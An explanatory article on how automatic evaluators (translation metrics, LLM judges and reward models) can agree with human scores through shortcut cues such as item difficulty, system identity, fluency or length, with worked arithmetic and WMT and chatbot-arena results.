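# Shortcut Cues in Tests of Automatic Evaluators: How Judges and Reward Models Can Score Well Without Judging Quality

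## What evaluators are, how they are tested, and what counts as a shortcut

An automatic evaluator is a program that scores or ranks texts. For example, a translation evaluator should give a low score to "I don't speak Spanish!" as a translation of the Italian "Non parliamo italiano", which means "We don't speak Italian." Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* and score the translation at 25%. The shared task is the yearly competition among evaluators at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. An evaluator that received only the English sentence could not detect the mistranslation, because the sentence has no faults as English.

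Such an evaluator could still do respectably in a competition. If the bad translations in the test data also tend to be in clumsy English, a program that only penalises clumsy English will agree with the human judges much of the time. Anyone who looks only at the agreement figure will conclude that the program can tell good translations from bad ones. People act on these figures. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, point out that later research adopts the evaluators that come out best at WMT, and that these evaluators shape the next generation of translation systems. Developers also use evaluators to rank chatbots and to train them.

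### Three kinds of evaluator

Translation metrics, the oldest kind of evaluator, give each translation a numerical score. BLEU and chrF count the strings of words or characters that a translation shares with a reference, which is a human translation of the same source. Newer metrics such as COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained on human ratings. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) explains that both also come in reference-free versions, which take only the source and the translation. Metrics for summaries work in much the same way, although *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) also lists a "summary-only" type, which ignores the source text and checks how well the summary reads.

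An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to assess an answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reprints a well-known set of instructions from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench. The judge receives a user's question and two answers, writes a short explanation, and ends by choosing one answer or declaring a tie. A judge can also be instructed to score a single text. The WMT25 organisers obtained such scores from twelve general-purpose models without special training or worked examples.

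A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers usually start from a language model, add a small output layer, and train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where someone has preferred one answer to the other. Training minimises −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the number for the preferred answer, r₂ is the number for the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which converts the gap r₁ − r₂ into the probability that people prefer the first answer. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. The formula uses only the gap and doesn't specify which feature of the preferred answer should produce it. Developers then use the model to pick the best of several sampled answers, or to provide the reward when they train a chatbot.

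### Testing evaluators against people

Researchers call the testing of evaluators meta-evaluation, to distinguish it from evaluating the texts themselves. Dai and colleagues describe a typical set-up for summaries. Each of J systems (models or people) responds to each of N items (source texts, questions or prompts, or segments in translation). The evaluator scores each of the N × J resulting texts, and a human labels each one.

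The labels take several forms. A direct rating is a position on a scale. Most WMT25 annotators used a slider on which 0% meant broken, 33% flawed, 66% good and 100% perfect. Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), trained annotators instead mark each error with its type and severity, and a formula converts these marks into a score. At WMT25 a minor error generally subtracted one point and a major error five, so one major and two minor errors gave a score of −7. For chatbot answers the usual label is a pairwise preference, which shows that a rater preferred one answer to another but not whether either is good.

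Agreement between scores and labels can then mean two different things, as an invented example with two items and three systems shows.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1, human | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Item 1, evaluator | 80 | 85 | 40 |
| Item 2, human | 70 | 80 | 30 |
| Item 2, evaluator | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| Mean, human | 80 | 75 | 40 |
| Mean, evaluator | 80 | 72.5 | 45 |

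At the system level, researchers average each system's scores and compare the averages. In this example, the evaluator puts the systems in the same order as the humans do. At the item level, researchers compare the responses to one item at a time, and the evaluator gets A and B the wrong way round on both items. The two errors cancel in the averages. Real evaluators can also do well at the system level and poorly at the item level. Over the 14 language pairs with references at WMT25, the language model GPT-4.1 tied for first place at the system level, with an agreement of 0.849 on the competition's measure. At the item level it scored 0.489, behind the simple character-matching metric chrF at 0.554.

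The choice of statistic also matters. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. If humans give four systems 71, 72, 73 and 10, and an evaluator gives them 73, 72, 71 and 10, the correlation is 0.999, even though the evaluator reverses the order of the three good systems. The correlation is high because both score the fourth system far below the rest. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the evaluator orders as the humans do, excluding pairs with tied human scores. Here it is three pairs out of six, or 50%, which random guessing would achieve on average. Shayegh and Kazemi recount that pairwise accuracy was introduced into translation research because outlying systems can distort Pearson correlation in this way. At the system level, WMT has since moved to a "soft" version, which compares the statistical confidence in each ordering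 based on human scores with that based on the evaluator's scores. Pairwise accuracy also suits preference labels, where a reward model is correct on a pair if it scores the preferred answer higher.

### Where shortcut cues come from

A shortcut cue is a feature that predicts the human label in the test data but isn't the quality the evaluator is supposed to judge. The cue only has to correlate with the labels in that particular dataset, and need not have caused anyone to give a high or low mark.

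Some cues come from the test item itself. Every system does worse on a hard source sentence, so a program that recognises hard sentences can predict low marks before anybody has translated them. The WMT25 organisers used a program that estimates difficulty from the source alone to select hard test material.

Other cues identify the system that wrote the text. A strong system produces mostly good texts, so an evaluator that could recognise the system would be right much of the time without assessing the text itself. A system's usual style can make it recognisable. Lambert prints answers to the same question from two versions of the Tülu 3 language model, one from before training on preferences and one from after. The answers contain similar information, but the later version's answer is longer and uses numbered lists with bold headings.

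Length, formatting and fluency are also features of the response itself, and they vary between answers from the same system. Cues are therefore sorted by origin, and one feature can have two origins. An answer may be long because the system always writes at length, or because the question called for a long answer.

Finally, the way a test presents answers can supply cues that the texts do not contain, such as the order of two answers or a label showing who wrote them. The MT-Bench instructions tell the judge to ignore order, length and the names of the assistants, which suggests that the people who wrote the instructions expected all three to bias the judge. Experiments that swap the order or attach a false label can test whether such instructions work.

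### Cues that are also part of quality

The order in which a judge reads answers and the company names attached to them have no bearing on the answers' quality. Fluency is harder to classify as a shortcut because it is part of a translation's quality. Shayegh and colleagues define fluency as the grammatical correctness and naturalness of a translation, and adequacy as how well it conveys the meaning of the source. MQM annotators mark errors of both kinds, and both lower the score. A program that receives only the English translation and penalises clumsy English is therefore measuring part of what the human label measures.

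Shayegh and colleagues split the MQM penalties in five WMT test sets into an adequacy part and a fluency part. Ranking the systems by fluency penalties alone gave the same order as the full MQM score for 76% of system pairs on average, compared with 96% for adequacy penalties alone. Some of this agreement is automatic because the total includes both parts. But the two parts ranked 26% to 33% of system pairs in opposite orders, and on those pairs an evaluator that agrees with one part must disagree with the other.

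The weight of fluency also depends on which systems the organisers include. If all the systems write well and differ mainly in accuracy, the adequacy penalties vary more and decide the ranking. Shayegh and Kazemi measure this with β, the variance of the adequacy scores across systems divided by the sum of the adequacy and fluency variances. The variances in the 2025 paper give a β of about 0.69 for English to German in 2024 and about 0.88 for Chinese to English in 2023. An evaluator that judged fluency well but adequacy poorly would therefore have had a better chance in the English to German competition than in the Chinese to English one.

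Researchers disagree about how to handle this imbalance. In 2025 Shayegh and colleagues treated the part that comes from system selection as something to reduce, and added artificial systems to the test to even it out. Shayegh and Kazemi abandon that aim. They argue that only a departure from the true mix of systems would be an undesirable bias, and that nobody knows the true mix. They propose that the tester choose β openly and reweight the real systems to match. This position seems more defensible, but someone still has to decide how much fluency should count, which may differ between a medical leaflet and an advertisement.

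Length in chatbot answers raises a similar difficulty, made worse because a bare preference has no separate parts to inspect. Lambert holds that style is bound up with information and that average users often like longer, more complete answers, but also that longer answers can *feel* more thorough or trustworthy to someone evaluating quickly. Length can therefore be both a sign of quality and a shortcut cue, and a single vote can reflect both. The MT-Bench instructions do not resolve this, since the judge is told to consider depth and level of detail but not to let length influence the evaluation, although more detail usually takes more words.

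None of this justifies the English-only scorer, which would give "I don't speak Spanish!" the same mark as a translation of any Italian sentence. The problem is that it could pass as a judge of translation on a test of translation quality when it measures only fluency. Measuring fluency would be fine if its makers offered it as a fluency checker.

### The hypothesis-only baseline

The standard check for this problem comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label depends on both sentences, so a model that receives only the hypothesis should have little basis for choosing it. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained such a model on each of ten datasets. On SNLI, a large dataset from Stanford,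 the model labelled 69.0% of the test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. Hypothesis-only models beat that baseline on six of the ten datasets.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found much the same at the same time, using a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs. They traced the clues to how people had written the data. Crowd workers saw a photo caption and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. To do this quickly, many put "not" or "nobody" in the false sentence, replaced specific words with general ones in the true sentence, and added a purpose to the sentence that might be true. The guidelines may have encouraged this, since their example of a true sentence described running dogs as "animals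 outdoors", and both words became typical of true sentences in the dataset. Gururangan and colleagues stress that no single example is incorrect. The fault is in the distribution of the sample, so reading examples one at a time does not reveal it.

An input-ablated baseline is a model from which researchers deliberately withhold part of the input that the task requires. Researchers still build these baselines, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026). Later work has narrowed what one may conclude from either their success or their failure.

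*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) concludes that a high score on partial input shows only that models given the whole input *might* be ignoring the context. Srikanth and Rudinger collected examples that a model could label correctly from the hypothesis alone or from simple word counts, then rewrote only the premise so that the correct label changed. They produced 600 edited examples, including some from a related task. A model that had only memorised the give-away words would fail on these. A model with the full input scored above 70% on every type of edit except the change from "neither" to "implies", where it scored 42%. The model therefore did use the premise, but unevenly.

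A low score from a partial-input model doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts either. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) constructed data with a code split between the premise and the hypothesis, so that the label was fully predictable from the two sentences together but not from either alone. They then looked for something similar in SNLI. Adding the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had failed. In one of these, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis described a boy crying. Children in captions that mention cameras tend to be smiling, and the model correctly answered "contradicts".

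The method can also be applied to translation evaluators, with the source as the premise, the translation as the hypothesis, and the human score as the label. Translation researchers have built such baselines, called sentinel metrics, and *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) lists versions that receive only the translation, only the source, or only the reference. Unlike a hypothesis, which can only be labeled in relation to a premise, a translation can be well or badly written on its own. A baseline that receives only the translation may therefore score well partly because it detects real differences in quality.

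## Why agreement scores can reward a cue: the arithmetic

A scorer can agree with human labels without reading any of the texts, and simple arithmetic shows how closely. Suppose the scorer has only the average human score for each item, or only the average for each system. Its agreement then depends on how much of the variation in human scores lies between items or between systems, and on which responses the tester compares.

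### Splitting a human score into parts

One can write any human score as a sum of four parts:

hᵢⱼ = μ + aⱼ + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here hᵢⱼ is the human score for system i's response to item j, and μ is the average of all the scores. The item effect aⱼ is item j's average minus μ, so it is negative for hard items. The system effect bᵢ is system i's average minus μ. The remainder eᵢⱼ is the score hᵢⱼ minus the sum of μ, aⱼ and bᵢ. In the earlier table of two items and three systems, the overall human average is 65, item 1 averages 70 and System A averages 80. The item effect is 5 and the system effect is 15, so the sum is 65 + 5 + 15 = 85. The human gave System A's response to item 1 a score of 90, so the remainder is 5.

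The remainder consists of whatever is specific to one response, such as a mistranslated word, and any annotator mistakes. Predicting it usually requires reading the response.

When every system responds to every item, the item effects, system effects and remainders are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the scores. In the small table, the variances are about 25 for items, 317 for systems and 50 for the remainder. System effects make up 81% of the total because System C is much worse than the other two. Without it, they would make up only 9%. The shares therefore depend heavily on which systems the organisers included.

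### What each scorer gets under each grouping

In a larger invented test, items account for 0.3 of the variance, systems for 0.1 and the remainder for 0.6. The item-average scorer gives each response the average human score for its item, and the system-average scorer gives it the average for its system.

*Ties Matter* (2023) defines three ways to compute agreement on individual texts. With no grouping, the tester computes one pooled correlation over all the texts. With grouping by item, the tester computes a correlation across systems for each item, then averages over the items. With grouping by system, the tester computes a correlation across items for each system, then averages over the systems.

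Pearson correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. The item-average scorer's output varies only with aⱼ, so its covariance with the human scores is the variance of aⱼ, or 0.3. Its standard deviation is √0.3, and the human scores' standard deviation is 1. The pooled correlation is therefore 0.3/√0.3 = √0.3 ≈ 0.55. The same steps give √0.1 ≈ 0.32 for the system-average scorer. In both cases, the correlation is the square root of the share of the human scores' variance that the scorer reproduces.

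Grouping by item changes both results. Among responses to the same item, μ and aⱼ are constant, so only the system effect and the remainder vary, with a combined variance of 0.7. The item-average scorer gives all these responses the same score, so its correlation is zero divided by zero, which *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* lists as 0. The system-average scorer gets √(0.1/0.7) ≈ 0.38, slightly more than before, because the variance of the system effects is unchanged but the total variance is smaller.

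Grouping by system does the reverse. Within one system, the item effects and the remainder vary, and their combined variance is 0.9. The item-average scorer gets √(0.3/0.9) ≈ 0.58, and the system-average scorer gets nothing because it gives every response in the group the same score.

| What the scorer reproduces | Pooled | Grouped by item | Grouped by system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item averages | 0.55 | 0 | 0.58 |
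| System averages | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Remainder only | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

A real program would have to estimate these averages. If its estimates of item difficulty correlate at 0.5 with the true item effects, its pooled correlation halves, to about 0.27. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* reports that on English to German at WMT24, a baseline that received only the source sentence had a correlation of 0.262 pooled and 0 by item.

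The same paper proves that the Pearson correlation of two sets of scores equals the correlation of all the differences between pairs of scores within each set, which explains why item difficulty counts for so much in a pooled correlation. With 20 systems and 1,000 items, a pooled correlation in effect compares each response with 19,999 others, of which only 19 answer the same item. Predicting which item was harder therefore helps in nearly all the comparisons. This dependence on difficulty also works against good evaluators. When DiIanni and Deutsch added the same random amount to every score for an item, which preserves the order of the systems within that item, the pooled correlation was the only one of their four statistics to fall.

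Grouping by item is less helpful against the system cue. Suppose an evaluator reads every text and outputs the human score plus enough random noise to give it a pooled correlation of 0.32, the same as the system-average scorer's. Grouping by item lowers the noisy evaluator's correlation to 0.27 and raises the system-average scorer's to 0.38. Grouping works as intended against the item-average scorer, whose correlation drops from 0.55 to 0. A less noisy evaluator with the same pooled correlation of 0.55 still gets 0.48 by item.

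Both scorers fail under one further grouping. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, take two systems at a time and subtract one system's score from the other's on each item. They correlate the human differences with the evaluator's differences across items, square the result, and average over all pairs of systems. The subtraction removes the item effect. The system-average scorer produces the same difference on every item, so it has no variation to correlate. But the statistic estimates how much human annotation an evaluator could save, and Gao and colleagues warn against reading it as agreement. Squaring gives an evaluator that reverses the human judgments the same score as one that matches them.

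The choice of grouping affects the ranking of real evaluators too. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) tested twelve measures, each pairing one of four groupings with one of three correlation coefficients, on SummEval, a dataset of rated summaries. Any two measures ranked the evaluators differently, and the rankings diverged more when the groupings differed. The paper uses "item level" for what *Ties Matter* calls grouping by system.

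### Agreement on system averages

System-level agreement compares only the systems' average scores, and the system-average scorer reproduces the human averages exactly. It therefore gets a correlation of 1 and orders every pair of systems correctly. For a test with 20 systems and 1,000 items, it needs only 20 numbers and doesn't have to read any of the 20,000 texts. A scorer that reproduced only the remainders could not rank the systems, because the remainders average to zero for every system, even though it did far better than the system-average scorer on individual texts.

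A scorer needs fewer than 20 numbers to get a high Pearson correlation if one system is far worse than the rest. In the earlier example with human scores of 71, 72, 73 and 10, a scorer that gives the fourth system 0 and the others 1 has a correlation above 0.999.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found cases like this in the 2019 WMT results. They marked a system as an outlier if its human score lay more than 2.5 standard deviations from the median, using a robust estimate of the standard deviation that outliers barely affect. YiSi-2, a metric that compares the translation with the source, had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores over 22 English-to-German systems, but −0.01 without the two outliers. Removing them lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.97 to 0.81. An outlier can also lower a metric's correlation. YiSi-2 gave a very poor English-to-Russian system a very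 high score, and its correlation was −0.77 with that system included and 0.13 without it.

These results show that a metric can get a high system-level correlation from very little information about the systems. They are not evidence that YiSi-2 recognised systems by name or style, since it does read the texts. Dropping the outliers does not fully solve the problem. As Mathur and colleagues point out, most metrics scored a poor Gujarati-to-English system too highly, and a correlation calculated without that system would hide the error.

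### Pairwise preferences

In preference data, both answers respond to the same prompt, so the comparison is already grouped by item. The prompt's difficulty affects both answers and gives no clue to the winner, but the models' names can still predict it.

Suppose a test samples three pairs of models equally often, and humans prefer the stronger model in 80%, 70% and 60% of comparisons. A scorer that always picks the stronger model agrees with (80% + 70% + 60%)/3 = 70% of the votes. No rule that uses only the models' names can do better on these votes. The result depends on the mix of pairs. If the most lopsided pair supplied 80% of the votes and the other two 10% each, the same scorer would get 77%. If the closest pair supplied 80% and the other two 10% each, it would get 63%.

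The variance example gives a similar figure. If system effects and remainders are normally distributed, a within-item correlation of r corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. The system-average scorer's correlation of 0.38 then corresponds to an accuracy of about 62%.

### How well names predict real votes

No published test of reward models or LLM judges seems to report the accuracy of an identity-only scorer beside theirs. Research on chatbot arenas comes close. In an arena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The sites usually rank models with the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each model a single strength and sets the probability that A beats B to σ(strength of A − strength of B). Reward models are trained with the same formula, but they score the text of each answer instead of giving each model a fixed strength. A Bradley–Terry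 leaderboard used to predict votes is therefore an identity-only scorer.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracks the share of decisive votes won by the higher-rated model. This share equals the accuracy of an identity-only scorer on those votes, but the study uses it to investigate whether voters have become harder to please. About 36% of all votes were ties or "both are bad" and so would not count.

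One can estimate the accuracy from another study. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models from Arena, the largest of these sites. They calculate that 72% of the votes cancel out, each paired with an opposite vote on the same two models. Half of the cancelling votes, or 36% of the total, went to the less popular model of the pair, so always picking the more popular one would have been right 64% of the time. The paper's abstract gives the share of cancelling votes as nearly two-thirds, which would raise the accuracy to about 67%.

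Both figures overstate how well the scorer does, because the same votes are used to pick the more popular model in each pair and to test that choice. The 52 models form 1,326 possible pairs, with 67 votes each on average. Even if voters had tossed coins, the more popular model would get about 55% of 67 votes. On the other hand, Arena deliberately matches models of similar strength more often, which makes names less useful. Moondra and colleagues found that the overall leaderboard gave the actual winner a probability above 70% in only about 11% of votes.

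*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports a similar figure for Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. A statistical model based on each chatbot's identity and five counts of formatting, such as bold text and lists, picked the winner in 63.5% of votes. Adding length and measures of language raised this only to 64.2%. These figures again come from the votes used to fit the model, and identity alone would probably score slightly lower.

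For comparison, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) tested evaluators on human preference pairs. The reward model InternLM2-7B-Reward agreed with 62.1% of them, and an ensemble of LLM judges agreed with 68.6%. An identity-only scorer might reach similar agreement. The votes and the mix of models differ between these studies, so only a test on the same pairs could show which evaluator agrees with more of them.

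*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did test an identity-only scorer on new votes, but it reports log loss instead of accuracy. Log loss penalises a forecast for giving the actual outcome a low probability. An average leaderboard, used to predict 41,507 Arena votes among 34 models, did only a little better than a forecast that treats all outcomes as equally likely. This is compatible with an accuracy between 60% and 70%. A forecaster who always gives the favourite a 64% chance, and is right 64% of the time, has a log loss of 0.653, against 0.693 for a coin toss.

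Frick and colleagues improved the predictions further by adding the prompt. Their program, P2L, produces a separate leaderboard for each prompt, using the prompt but neither answer. It improved on the average leaderboard by several times as much as the average leaderboard improved on the uninformed forecast. The prompt is useless alone in a pairwise test, but it helps when combined with the models' names because models have different strengths. For instance, P2L tended to send mathematics to OpenAI's o1 and creative writing to a version of Gemini. These differences are part of the remainder in the variance formula, so some of the remainder is also predictable without reading the response.

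An evaluator that receives anonymous answers would have to recognise the models by their habits. Results from Zilinskas and colleagues indicate how much one habit, the use of bold text, overlaps with model identity. A one-standard-deviation increase in bold text went with 29.1% higher odds of winning, but only 11.0% higher once they accounted for which model wrote the answer. Much of bold text's apparent advantage therefore came from models that use a lot of it and also win often, for whatever reason.

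### Limits of the algebra

The square-root formulas assume that item effects, system effects and remainders are uncorrelated. A complete table guarantees this, but arenas send different prompts to different models, and Compar:IA users chose which two models to compare in 19% of decisive votes. If stronger models tend to receive harder prompts, the two effects partly offset each other and the shares no longer add up to 100%. The formulas also apply only to linear correlation. Rank-based statistics follow different rules, especially when many scores are tied.

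Giving each system a single effect is also a simplification. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested the corresponding assumption of one score per model on Arena votes and found that it misstates the odds between related models. A table of win rates for each pair would avoid this error, but it needs far more votes.

The algebra cannot show whether a real evaluator uses a cue. In the worked example, an evaluator that reads every text can have the same by-item correlation as the system-average scorer, 0.38, if its scores are noisy enough. Its pooled correlation would then be 0.44 instead of 0.32, but a real evaluator may partly read the text and partly recognise the system, and many such combinations produce the same pair of correlations. A system effect is also a real difference in average quality as humans judged it, so an evaluator may usually prefer the stronger system's answers because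 it recognises the system or because the answers are better.

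## Translation metrics denied the source, the reference or the translation

### An evaluator that uses only the system's name

The 2023 WMT competition included a baseline called Random-sysname, which scores a translation using only the name of the system that wrote it. *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2023) explains that a hash function assigns each name an arbitrary but repeatable whole number from 0 to 9. The program then draws a score for each of that system's translations from a normal distribution with this number as its mean and a standard deviation of 2. If one system's name gives 7 and another's gives 3, the first system's translations will usually score higher, whether or not they are better.

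Random-sysname got an official score of 0.529, compared with 0.696 for BLEU and 0.825 for the winner, XCOMET-Ensemble. The official score is a weighted average of ten results. One is pairwise accuracy on the systems of all three language pairs, which has triple weight. The other nine are three results for each language pair: a system-level Pearson correlation, a pooled Pearson correlation over individual translations, and pairwise accuracy among translations of the same segment, with credit for predicting ties. The organisers convert each correlation r to (r + 1)/2 so that it runs from 0 to 1, as accuracy does. A correlation of zero therefore becomes 0.5, and 0.529 is close to what an evaluator with no information would get.

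The program always distinguishes systems with different hash values, but it has no information about which systems are good, so any agreement with the human ranking is luck. Its system-level correlations were 0.357 for English to German, 0.209 for Hebrew to English and 0.093 for Chinese to English. With about a dozen systems, random numbers typically give a correlation about 0.3 above or below zero, so even 0.357 is unremarkable.

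Random-sysname's score is therefore a lower bound, and the system-average scorer, which has each system's true human average, would do far better. The competition did not include this scorer, but the scoring formula implies a minimum score for it. Its system-level results would be perfect and carry half the weight, so they would contribute 0.5. Its pooled correlations could not be negative, which adds at least 0.125. On the last three results, it would do at least as well as a scorer that tied every pair of translations, which adds about 0.075. The total is at least 0.70, slightly more than BLEU's, without any use of the texts. A real evaluator could only estimate the averages, so it would score lower.

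### Three evaluators with part of the input missing

Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, trained three baselines, called sentinel metrics, to predict the human score of a translation. One receives only the translation, one only the source and one only the reference. The source-only and reference-only sentinels give every translation of a segment the same score, because their input doesn't depend on the translation.

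All three sentinels have the same design. XLM-RoBERTa large, a language model trained on text in many languages, converts the input into a list of numbers. A small network with two hidden layers, of 512 and 128 units, turns that list into a single score. Training minimises the mean squared error between the sentinel's score and the human score. Perrella and colleagues used data from the WMT competitions between 2017 and 2022, training each sentinel for one pass on direct ratings from 2017 to 2020 and then for one pass on MQM scores. They tested the sentinels on the 2023 data.

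Under this loss, the best possible prediction is the average human score among all cases with the same input. For the source-only sentinel, that is the average score of translations of a given source sentence, or μ + aⱼ in the notation of the variance formula, so this sentinel in effect estimates segment difficulty. The reference-only sentinel estimates difficulty less directly, from a human translation of the same sentence. The translation-only sentinel can also learn to judge fluency.

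### The translation-only sentinel in the official ranking

Perrella and colleagues added the translation-only sentinel to the WMT23 ranking on individual translations, which averages six of the ten official results. The sentinel came 10th of 33 with a score of 0.626. COMET and BLEURT-20, two established neural metrics that compare the translation with a reference, both scored 0.622.

| | Translation-only | COMET |
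|---|---|---|
| English to German, pooled correlation | 0.561 | 0.432 |
| Hebrew to English, pooled correlation | 0.339 | 0.401 |
| Chinese to English, pooled correlation | 0.580 | 0.396 |
| English to German, accuracy within segments | 0.562 | 0.574 |
| Hebrew to English, accuracy within segments | 0.483 | 0.532 |
| Chinese to English, accuracy within segments | 0.473 | 0.514 |

COMET beat the sentinel on all three language pairs when the test compared translations of the same segment. The sentinel overtook COMET because of two large leads in pooled correlation.

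The comparison also favours the sentinel because it was trained on MQM scores from earlier years, and the human scores at WMT23 were MQM scores too. According to Freitag and colleagues, the versions of COMET and BLEURT-20 in the competition were trained on direct ratings. Part of the sentinel's advantage may therefore come from training on the way MQM annotators mark. The ranking is still flawed, because it places a metric that cannot detect a mistranslation above two that can.

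### What grouping changes

Perrella and colleagues then recomputed the Pearson correlations under each of the three groupings. The table shows some of their results for Chinese to English, with each metric's rank in brackets. Metrics share a rank when a significance test does not clearly separate them, so a rank of 4th does not mean exactly three metrics did better.

| | Pooled | Grouped by system | Grouped by segment |
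|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 (1st) | 0.610 (1st) | 0.421 (2nd) |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.580 (3rd) | 0.578 (2nd) | 0.201 (11th) |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.540 (4th) | 0.561 (3rd) | 0 (14th) |
| Reference-only sentinel | 0.506 (5th) | 0.525 (4th) | 0 (14th) |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 (7th) | 0.378 (9th) | 0.434 (1st) |
| COMET | 0.396 (9th) | 0.345 (12th) | 0.364 (4th) |
| BLEU | 0.119 (19th) | 0.093 (20th) | 0.208 (11th) |

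The source-only sentinel's correlation rises slightly when the tester groups by system and disappears when the tester groups by segment, as the arithmetic predicts for an item cue. Its pooled correlation also sets a minimum for the effect of difficulty in these data. By the square-root formula, a correlation of 0.540 means that at least 29% of the variance in the human scores lay between segments. The same calculation gives at least 22% for English to German and at least 11% for Hebrew to English.

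Random-sysname shows the opposite pattern, as expected of a system cue. Its English to German correlation was 0.064 pooled, 0.124 by segment and −0.015 by system.

Perrella and colleagues give the number of names in a sentence as an example of a possible item cue, because it may predict difficulty but should be the same in every translation.

GEMBA-MQM, which moved from 7th to 1st, is an LLM judge that prompts GPT-4 to mark errors in the MQM style. It was not trained to reproduce human scores. Perrella and colleagues suggest that it was therefore less likely to have learned cues such as difficulty, and conclude that pooling and grouping by system favour metrics trained on human scores.

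Other results in the same paper make this explanation less certain. On Chinese to English, mbr-metricx-qe, which uses a trained metric to compare the translation with alternatives from another translation system, rose from 6th to 1st. The paper also repeats the analysis with Kendall's τ, which depends on the order of scores, not the size of the gaps between them. The source-only sentinel still drops to the bottom under segment grouping. But GEMBA-MQM is already ahead of all three sentinels in the pooled version, with 0.457 against 0.404 for the best of them, so its poor pooled rank on Chinese to English depended partly on the choice of Pearson correlation.

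With segment grouping, the translation-only sentinel still tied with BLEU on Chinese to English. On English to German its correlation was 0.396, above BLEU at 0.310 and chrF at 0.336. Within a segment, the sentinel can still use both real differences in fluency and the habits of particular systems, and these results do not separate the two effects.

Grouping by segment also explains an odd result from the original competition. The metric prismSrc uses a translation model to calculate how probable a translation is, given the source. Freitag and colleagues found that for English to German its pooled correlation with human scores was moderate, at 0.425, but its system-level correlation was negative, at −0.327. When Perrella and colleagues grouped the scores by segment, the correlation was only 0.102. Most of the pooled correlation therefore came from comparisons between different segments. One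 likely reason is that the model gives lower probabilities to translations of unusual or difficult sentences, which annotators also tend to mark down. This pattern helps predict where errors occur, but not which system is better.

### A second comparison of the groupings

*Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison on the WMT23 English-to-German data. It uses Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, and keeps the number of translations the same under both groupings.

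| | Pooled | Grouped by segment |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XL | 0.705 | 0.461 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.621 | 0.462 |
| COMET | 0.584 | 0.461 |
| BLEU | 0.190 | 0.303 |

Three metrics that looked quite different in the pooled test were nearly equal within segments. Agrawal and colleagues suggest this is because most neural metrics are trained to score one translation at a time and never to compare translations of the same source. They attribute BLEU's rise to its original purpose of comparing several translations of one source.

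GEMBA-MQM was not trained on human scores, yet its correlation fell more than COMET's. A fall is therefore not reliable evidence that a metric learned difficulty as a shortcut. An evaluator that detects errors properly will also give lower scores to segments where systems make more errors, and this raises its correlation only when the test compares scores across different segments.

Comparisons within a segment are also harder because the translations may be almost equally good. Agrawal and colleagues repeated the test on segments where no translation had major errors, and the correlation dropped to 0.250 for XCOMET-XL and 0.368 for GEMBA-MQM. Many of these translations had tied or nearly tied human scores, so small annotation mistakes could easily change their order. A low correlation by segment can reflect this noise as well as a weak evaluator.

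### Whether the leading metrics learned the same cues

Two versions of XCOMET and two of MetricX ranked above all the sentinels in the pooled Chinese to English test. Perrella and colleagues suspected that these four metrics had learned some of the same cues as the sentinels, so they correlated the metrics' scores with the sentinels' scores. XCOMET-Ensemble correlated more strongly with the source-only sentinel (0.750) than with the human scores (0.650). The same was true of the other three, whose correlations with that sentinel were between 0.690 and 0.736. GEMBA-MQM's correlation with the source-only sentinel was only 0.315.

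Perrella and colleagues acknowledge that the four metrics probably correlate highly with the sentinels partly because they are built alike. All are neural networks of the same general type, trained to predict human scores from largely the same data, so they could make similar mistakes even on translations where difficulty plays no part. But the researchers still consider the high correlations a reason to doubt the metrics, because the source-only sentinel never receives the translation.

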